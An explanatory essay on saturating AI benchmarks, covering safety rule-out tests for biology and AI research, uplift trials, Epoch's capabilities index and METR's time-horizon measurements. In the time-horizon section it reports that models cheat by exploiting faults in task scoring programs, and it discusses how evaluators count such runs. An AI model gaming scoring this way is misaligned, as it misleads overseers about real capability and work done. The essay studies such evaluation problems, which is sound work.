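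An error in the human baseline can therefore lead to the wrong safeguards. If the undergraduates' true average is 50%, a model that scores 55% is better than they are, yet the developer would rule the skill out. A baseline that is too low, perhaps because the participants had no incentive to try hard, makes the risk look greater than it is. Developers thus have an interest in a high human score when they make safety decisions, even though a low one makes the model look good in advertising.

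A low score is also reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability. A model that refuses questions can appear unable to answer them, as Claude Fable 5 did on GPQA Diamond, but a user who got around the refusals would still get the answers. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic therefore also ran versions of Opus 4.6 without the training that makes it refuse, and reported the highest score from any version.

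### What replaced the saturated tests

By February 2026, many of Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule anything out. The table shows the position for Opus 4.6 in three areas.

| Area | Automated tests | Other evidence or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Help for a state's weapons programme, mainly biological | "Largely saturated" | Trials with people and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model |
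| Automating AI research | Model roughly at the rule-out thresholds | A survey of 16 staff and impressions of the model's work |
| Cyberattacks | All saturated | Harder tests and closer monitoring, both still to come |

"Saturated" is used loosely in the last row. Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the tasks in Cybench, but it had 30 attempts at each. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt would solve 96% of tasks with 30 attempts. Opus 4.6 scored 66% on CyberGym with one attempt, which appears to leave plenty of room to improve. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress in this area, partly because its staff had seen abilities in the model that the tests did not capture.

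Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in biology by having people attempt tasks with and without the model. In a trial that called for creative plans, participants with the model did about twice as well as those without it, but experts did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In another trial, groups that used the model to write virology protocols made significantly fewer critical errors, though errors that would have made a protocol unworkable still occurred. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for substantially helping a state programme, but called this conclusion less clear than it would like.

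The threshold for AI research is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. One automated task measured how many times faster a model could make a program run. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a LessWrong post, reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup in an experimental harness. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. Exceeding that mark on one well-defined task is still far from doing a researcher's job, so Anthropic surveyed its own staff. It reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

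METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "less than 50%", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, so the follow-up could only lower the apparent risk. One of the five never answered the question directly. Staff could also see from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to help decide whether the threshold applied.

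Other estimates from inside the company differ widely for a single model. The newsletter The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the system card's estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6, which range from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. METR was not fully independent here, because Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though the criticism appeared without redactions.

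The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.6* objects to the whole procedure. If a model aces every test for a property, its author argues, "either you should presume property [X] or you needed better tests". Anthropic would accept the second half, since it says it needs harder tests and better measurements. The disagreement is over what to do until those exist. In the example above, the evaluators are left with a 20% to 28% chance that the model has a dangerous skill. If that skill could cause a pandemic, this chance might be reason enough to act as if the model had it.

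Anthropic did roughly that for AI research. It prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy requires above the threshold, and it already had the required level of security, so few safeguards depended on the staff survey. The objection is stronger for biology because Anthropic did not do the same there and judged that the model did not merit the next level of safeguards.

By May, Anthropic was also using another of its models as the reference point. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison is a sensible way to avoid repeating a full assessment for a weaker model, but it is only as reassuring as the assessment of the stronger one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each model only has to be no worse than an increasingly capable predecessor, the comparison can hide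 a worrying absolute level of risk.

### Expert-level answers and novices in a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and describes it as a measure of practical knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Leading models have outscored expert virologists on the test.

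Human scores on tests of this kind need careful interpretation. On the related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, experts answered sets of questions matched to their specialities, while a model answers every question. As with MMLU's expert baseline, perhaps no single specialist could match the experts' score across the whole test.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but no language models. Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled the procedure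 for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received objectives but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the model group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6.

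The model group showed signs of a benefit on smaller steps. On growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a statistical analysis chosen after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that help from a model multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

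These results don't contradict the virology scores. The written test compares a model with an expert on the same questions, while the trial compares beginners who have a model with beginners who have a search engine.

A model's knowledge may not help a beginner with an experiment, for several reasons. Experts write the test questions and include the relevant details in the right terms, whereas a beginner has to know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. Most of the virology questions come with an image, but 40% of the model group never uploaded one. Models often gave wrong answers about the materials for one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

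A lack of manual skill can also hide a real gain in knowledge. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of finding the right instructions from 60% to 90%, but only one beginner in ten can carry them out. The completion rate then rises from 6% to 9%. In groups of this size, that means about seven people instead of five, a difference that a trial with 153 participants would be unlikely to detect.

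Low completion rates reduced this trial's ability to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is therefore itself a weak rule-out test. If models doubled the odds, it would miss the effect about 64% of the time, and if they had no effect, it would find no significant difference about 95% of the time. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower the chance of a doubling only from 50% to about 40% after a non-significant result. The result is stronger evidence against larger effects. By the same calculation, the chance of a tripling would fall from 50% to 22%.

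The trial also tested old models. It began in June 2025 with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and participants could use GPT-5 only from August, in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case at the frontier. Both the models and people's skill in using them have improved since.

Repeating the trial for every new model would be impractical. The participants' sessions alone totaled more than 20,000 hours, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. A staff survey takes days, which helps explain why a developer would rely on one despite its faults. As a compromise, developers could run large trials occasionally and use them to check which quicker tests predict the results.

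### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report can earn a point, half a point or nothing on each. For human baselines, the criteria cover who took part, the uncertainty in the human score, how much time people had, what resources they could use and what motivated them to do well. Developers must put all this in their own report on the model, even if the benchmark's makers have already published it, so that readers can find the evidence in one place.

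In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scores 55% is below the experts' average but within the interval, so a careful developer could not conclude that it was worse than experts.

A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison. Acceptable reasons are that the study would be illegal, unsafe or too expensive, or that models already score so far above experts that a human score would no longer be informative. The second reason will apply to more tests as they saturate. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which scores would worry them, but those experts would have the same difficulty as Anthropic in working out what a score means for real-world risk.

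For full credit, developers must also say which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those ranges before running the test. This requirement guards against developers moving a threshold after a model crosses it. It would not have prevented the problem with Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had set the thresholds in advance. The model reached them, and the policy then left the decision to judgement.

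The standard assesses the quality of reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a clear account of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues also do not consider the standard's first version sufficient for trials with people or for experts' attempts to misuse a model, the evidence Anthropic turned to when its benchmarks saturated.

### Age and saturation as facts for regulators

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that regulators who rely on benchmarks should know how worn out they are. They write a benchmark score as

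s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic error such as the effect of contamination, ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. As models improve and the questions become familiar, B falls and the noise grows. If B halves, the variance of the noise quadruples, so the same score tells a regulator much less about the model than it did when the benchmark was new.

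When companies use benchmark results to show that they comply with the law, Esposito and Zhang want them to disclose the benchmark's difficulty, the date of its last substantial update and whether anyone has checked it for contamination. The companies would also have to disclose the qualifications and pay of the experts who wrote the hardest questions. Regulators should also require information on the test's age and saturation.

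Publishing a benchmark's live questions lets outsiders check them, but it also lets developers train on them, which lowers B. Publishing the procedures, such as who wrote the questions and when the makers retire them, exposes no answers and makes the makers more accountable. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping the questions secret and publishing the procedures. Their equations assume that exposure lowers validity and accountability raises it, so they don't prove that the recommendation works. The first assumption is plausible given the contamination of SWE-bench, but Esposito and Zhang don't measure either effect.

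Disclosing the details of tests for dangerous skills, such as questions about pathogens and a model's answers, could also help someone cause harm. Even a list of the topics on which a model does well might show that person where to look. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers withhold such details if an independent body, such as a government institute, sees them and vouches for them in the report. The public then has to trust that body, since nobody else can check the evidence.

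The argument about contamination also needs adjusting for rule-out tests. Esposito and Zhang are mainly concerned with companies that gain from high scores, but on a test of weapons knowledge a company gains from a low score. Memorised answers would make its model look more dangerous than it is. The more serious distortion comes from testing with too little effort, such as using a poor harness or leaving refusals unrecorded, which neither the benchmark's age nor its saturation would reveal.

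A company can disclose a benchmark's age by giving a date, but the benchmark's level of saturation depends on how saturation is defined. If a rule required companies to report saturation without specifying the formula, they could choose one that rates a test like SimpleBench "high" or one that rates it "low".

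## How a ceiling hides a trend, and how trends are measured past it

A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so models that improve at a constant rate appear to slow down near the top. This is easiest to see if we measure ability in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer. A score of 50% means one right answer per wrong answer, which gives log-odds of 0. Each added unit multiplies that ratio by about 2.7. In the invented example below, ability rises by exactly one unit a year.

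| Year | True log-odds | Score if every item is sound | Score if 5% of items are faulty | Log-odds calculated from the score with faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 69.5% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 90.5% | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 93.3% | 2.63 |

On the sound test, the yearly gain shrinks from 23 points in the first year to 3 in the fourth. Plotting log-odds instead of accuracy would restore the straight line there, but not on the test with faulty items, where every model loses 5% of the marks whatever it answers. On that test, the yearly gain in log-odds appears to fall from 0.92 to 0.38, although the models are improving as fast as before.

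An evaluator could correct for the faulty items by dividing each score by the ceiling before calculating the log-odds, but would need to know the ceiling almost exactly. The true ceiling of 95% gives a gain of 1.0 for the last year, while an estimate of 94% gives 1.6 and an estimate of 96% gives 0.7. An audit of 200 items would leave a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points in the estimated ceiling, which is too large for this correction.

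Luck also matters more near the top. The standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)), so on a sound test with 200 items it is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.53 at 98.2%. The real gain of one unit in the fourth year would be only about 1.6 standard errors of the difference between the two models' log-odds, too little to be sure that the newer model is better.

The opposite illusion occurs at the bottom of the scale. A model that starts at log-odds of −5 and gains one unit a year will score 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50.0%. Its yearly gain grows from one point to 23, which looks like a breakthrough. If the test has six options and the model guesses when it doesn't know, the first three scores all lie between 17% and 21%, so the early progress is hardly visible. Scores that rise from near zero to near the ceiling can therefore seem to speed up and then slow down even when the log-odds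 rise at a constant rate.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 before and after its correction

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, 48% in May 2026 and 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" it. The score rose about 43 points in the first ten months and about 50 in the next four.

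Only the first gain, from 5% to 48%, compares scores on the same problems, the original 50. The 97.6% comes from a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI published in June 2026. The correction may account for much of the second gain, since Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had answer keys that no correct solution could match, the ceiling was 58%, and the model that scored 48% had solved 83% of the sound problems. In that case, 35 of the second gain's 50 points would have come from the correction. This is an extreme case, because many of the errors may not have affected the scoring. Running May's best model on the corrected problems would show how large the effect was.

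OpenAI's results table gives comparable scores for several models on the corrected problems: 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 97.6% for Astra. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is about four problems, or 1.8 standard errors. Astra missed so few problems that one more mistake would have lowered its log-odds from 3.7 to 3.0, so the test can no longer measure the size of its lead.

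OpenAI also has a conflict of interest. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, points out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it is a reason to confirm the result on problems that the company has never had access to.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests

To follow progress for longer than a single test lasts, Epoch AI combines many tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's overview describes a version with 41 benchmarks. The index assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is

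expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. In log-odds, the expected score is α(C − D), so the index rests on the same assumption as the example above, except that each test has its own slope α.

A benchmark's slope determines how many index points a model must gain to raise its score by a given amount. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, about 145. WeirdML, which has models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, while the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but it saturates sooner.

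Models that have taken more than one test link those tests, and without such links the tests could not be placed on the same scale. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 88% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one, which are log-odds of 2 and −1. Dividing the difference of 3 by the slope shows that the harder test is 30 index points more difficult. Model B has taken only the harder test and scored 73%, which is log-odds of 1, so it is 20 points more capable than model A. The formula predicts a score of 98% for model B on the easier test. A chain of such links can connect a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even if they have no test in common.

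Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once and reports a 90% interval for each model. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and the index has no maximum.

#### When most of the tests are saturated

An index without a maximum can still lose precision at the top. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument that works only within a certain range. In one example, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 puts a model's ECI at 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% puts it at 176 ± 4. Near the top, a large change in capability produces only a small change in the score, so the same noise in the score makes the capability estimate much less certain.

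The post assumes that scores are equally noisy across the scale, which it acknowledges is a poor assumption near the ends. In Epoch AI's own model, the noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. With that model, the uncertainty at 95% would be about 1.7 points, less than half the post's figure but more than double the uncertainty at 50%.

Epoch AI's index includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. As older tests saturate, fewer of the best models' scores fall in this range, and these models' positions depend increasingly on a handful of new tests. Epoch AI has to keep adding hard benchmarks for the index to stay informative.

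Faulty items are also a problem, because the published formula sets the maximum score at 100% for every test. SWE-bench Verified probably has a ceiling of about 84%, which is within the range that counts as informative. Once several models had reached that ceiling, their equal scores would make them look equally capable, and the index would understate the best model's lead unless other tests revealed it.

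### Whether progress has accelerated

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, lists detecting such accelerations as one use for it, because automated AI research might cause one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for the same change in other measures and found an acceleration on three of them, but not on a new version of WeirdML. The WeirdML result is weak evidence against an acceleration, because there was only about a year of data from before models began to write out long reasoning. But the three measures that showed an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding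 correct results, which is harder to do for an essay or a business plan. The acceleration may therefore be real without extending to other kinds of work.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. A ten-point gain may be a small improvement on one part of the scale and a large one on another. If Lewis is right, "twice as fast" has no clear meaning, because relabelling the scale can change the ratio. For example, abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years show steady progress, but their squares, 1, 4, 9 and 16, rank the models in the same order and show an acceleration.

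The objection applies more to claims about capability in general than to claims about the index. On the ECI, a gain of ten points multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever on the scale the gain occurs. An acceleration in the index therefore means that the odds of success on fixed tests are growing faster. It doesn't follow that the models' usefulness, or their ability to do research, is growing faster by the same amount.

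A single number may also be too simple. According to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so the order of difficulty depends on who takes the test. The post therefore scores each test-taker on four abilities instead of one. A single scale may be good enough for comparing models with each other, but it is a doubtful way to measure how far a model is above or below people.

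#### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, made the acceleration dispute more pressing. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, which includes models the company had not released. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

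According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the data, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR suggests the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's early models scored below their real ability, which would make its later progress look too fast, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Only the first explanation is a reason to doubt the 1.9, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

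thezvi adds that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could read the data as a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the case.

Even if the acceleration is real, its cause is uncertain. METR believes that Anthropic's use of AI in its research accounts for most of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Spending includes staff and experiments as well as training runs,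 so both explanations could be partly right.

### METR's time horizon

METR tries to avoid an arbitrary scale by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the two hours refer to how long the task takes a person.

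To find out how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. The model then attempts each task six times.

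METR fits a curve to the model's results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% for any β. If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. This is close to the published figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and, by Naam's account of METR's chart, an 80% horizon of four hours.

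The 50% success rate is an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at a particular two-hour task may therefore all fail.

#### How the choice of tasks changes the trend

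The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) recalculated the trend after enlarging the task set from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. The second change raises the implied annual growth from tenfold to seventeenfold.

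This happened partly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR also re-estimated fewer models on the new tasks, so the two trends are based on slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty and considers them an improvement. But part of the change in the trend comes from the tasks, and that part doesn't show whether AI progress sped up between the two reports.

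The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. He found that between two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

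Fithian's result gives a reason to doubt part of the acceleration since 2024. METR estimated a time horizon of about six minutes for GPT-4o, from 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. More than half of that gain, measured in doublings, was in the range where longer tasks were not much harder, so a trend line that starts in 2024 includes some gains that were easier to make. This does not explain the later rise from about an hour to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's January figures, which METR later corrected for a statistical mistake.

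#### Where METR's tasks run out

The formula has no upper limit, but METR's set of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure, because a good estimate requires the model to fail a reasonable number of tasks. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

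Five tasks are too few to locate the 50% point. If all five take people 16 hours and a model has a 16-hour horizon, its success rate on them has a standard error of 22 percentage points. If β is 1, a success rate one standard error below 50% would give an estimated horizon of about six hours, and one standard error above would give about 42 hours. METR's interval for Mythos Preview is similarly wide, although it is also based on the shorter tasks.

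Human times are also uncertain for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. If the estimates are 50% too high, a model that completes half of these tasks will seem to have a horizon 50% longer than it really has.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, from two months earlier. This looked like a dramatic acceleration of the trend, but the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the lower end would have been no improvement on GPT-5.2. METR says its tasks could still show whether a much more capable model was ahead of the best public ones, but not by how much.

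Cheating adds more uncertainty, because some models exploit a fault in a task's scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches the runs for such cases, and several people review those it finds. In an invented example, a model honestly completes 40% of its runs on eight-hour tasks, fails 40% and cheats on 20%. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 50% if the evaluator removes the cheating runs, and 40% if cheating counts as failure. With β equal to 1, the corresponding horizons are 12 hours, 8 hours and 5.3 hours.

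In June 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating, and METR did not consider the results robust. None of the three scoring methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the work honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for work that nobody would accept.

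METR published new results on 20 November 2026. The update includes tasks far longer than the old ones, and progress on tasks with automatic checks is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

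The update also includes tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure performance at only one point in time, so they cannot show whether models are improving more slowly at judgement. Repeating the same tasks with later models would provide some evidence.

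### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, unlike much of the work that people do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them unrealistic because they involve no colleagues, few limits on resources, and rarely include penalties for mistakes. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of people. METR accepts much of the first criticism, saying that its times reflect how long the tasks take someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and that models do worse on messier tasks.

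Naam also compares the charts with data on real research tasks inside AI companies. Among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to a rise of about five points on the ECI, so forecasters have used the index to extend METR's chart beyond its longest tasks. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, and calculates that the extensions give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

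Part of this difference comes from whose working time is measured. An expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires, so a task that counts as ten hours on METR's scale might count as one hour at OpenAI. The remaining factor of three or four may reflect unclear instructions, faulty tools and goals that are hard to check.

Naam also says that the real horizon is growing much more slowly than forecast, but the evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and use METR's curve with β equal to 1, both March figures imply a 50% horizon of about 0.9 hours, and the October figures imply 2.6 and 3.2 hours.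 The horizon doubled about every four or five months, hardly slower than on METR's tasks.

Both results can hold because Naam looks at the 80% horizon and at the shorter period from June to October. If the 50% horizon was about three hours in October, the curve with β equal to 1 predicts an 80% horizon of about 45 minutes, but Naam finds 16 minutes. The agents seem to fail more short tasks than length alone would explain. The 80% figure, or a stricter one, is more relevant to an employer who wants to hand over work without checking it. The data give weaker support to the claim that progress on real work has nearly stopped, at least at OpenAI and at the 50% level.

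### Building tests with more room

In May 2026, Epoch AI proposed a recipe for tests that would saturate less quickly. A classic reasoning test uses only text, takes experts a few hours at most, is easy to grade and contains questions that experts can answer. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these four features:

- Adding images makes the questions harder for models, whose visual reasoning seems to lag behind their reasoning about text.
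- Making tasks longer could test whether a model learns from one game to the next, as people do, or whether it can write a compiler as good as the ones programmers use.
- Accepting work that is hard to grade allows tasks such as writing an article that is fit to publish.
- Going beyond what experts can do removes the human level as a natural end point.

Each change makes a test more expensive or its scores less certain, but Epoch AI considers all four directions far from exhausted.

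#### From 28% to 80% on furniture

Adding images to a benchmark may not be enough to delay saturation for long. At a staff meeting, Epoch AI laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual each part first appears in. The best models got about 40% right. ITHome describes a larger test on the same theme, the Furniture Assembly Benchmark, which Epoch AI published in September 2026. Staff assembled three pieces of furniture with deliberate mistakes and took 60 photographs at various stages. The model gets a photograph, the manual, a tool for enlarging the image and a program for running code. It has to say whether there is a mistake, which step it occurred in and roughly what is wrong.

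Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model of November 2025, scored 28%. GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 70% and Claude Opus 5 with 61%. The older 40% score isn't part of this trend because it comes from a different task. The rise from 28% to 80% is a gain of 2.3 log-odds units in about ten months. If log-odds kept rising at this pace, the best score would pass 95% around April 2027.

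That forecast is rough because a score of 80% on 60 photographs has a standard error of 5 points, or more if photographs of the same piece of furniture tend to be easy or hard together. But the top score was already about 80% in the month the test came out, and the results could show a rising trend only by including a model that was ten months old.

ITHome also reports that Kimi K3, the best open-weight model on this test, was about seven months behind the leading models, compared with 4.4 months in overall ability. Measuring a lag in months requires only the order of the scores and the models' release dates, so it avoids some of the trouble with scales, including Lewis's objection. The measure still fails at the ceiling, where chance determines the order of the models.

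#### Problems nobody has solved

FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI project, consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. Models are much further from saturating such problems than Tier 4. According to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis*, Astra's official run solved two of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and repeated attempts solved five.

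A score of two out of 68 is close to the floor. A later model that solved four would double it, but the difference could easily be luck. Unsolved problems also differ so much in difficulty that nobody knows what share a better model should solve. They are hard to reuse, too, because once a model has solved a problem and someone has published the solution, the next model may have learned it in training.

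For these reasons, each solved problem is more useful as a case study than as a point on a chart. OpenAI gives an example from number theory about the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra helped lower it to 186. Mathematicians can check the proof, and no human baseline is needed to see that the result is new. But the drop from 240 to 186 doesn't show how much better Astra is than earlier models at mathematics in general.

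#### Tasks without a top score

Optimisation tasks score a model on how good a result it achieves, such as how fast its program runs, so scores can keep improving after the model matches people. Epoch AI's examples include AlgoTune, which measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs, and ALE-bench, in which a model writes programs for difficult planning problems.

METR has used such a task to compare models with people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper up to that budget, after which the person is. METR's test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

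METR estimated that people need about 16 hours to gain each further 1% of speed, or around $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. People would have needed about $3,750 to match Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement, so the model cost more than twice as much if it used its whole budget.

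An expenditure horizon can keep rising long after models beat people on fixed questions, but it depends on an uncertain figure for human cost, which METR based on interviews with two contributors and an estimate by Opus 4.6. If people actually need $5,000 for each 1% gain, the models' horizons would be longer without any change in the models. The starting point also matters. The models began from a highly optimised program, where further gains are hard to find, and might have looked better or worse if they had begun from the 45-minute version.

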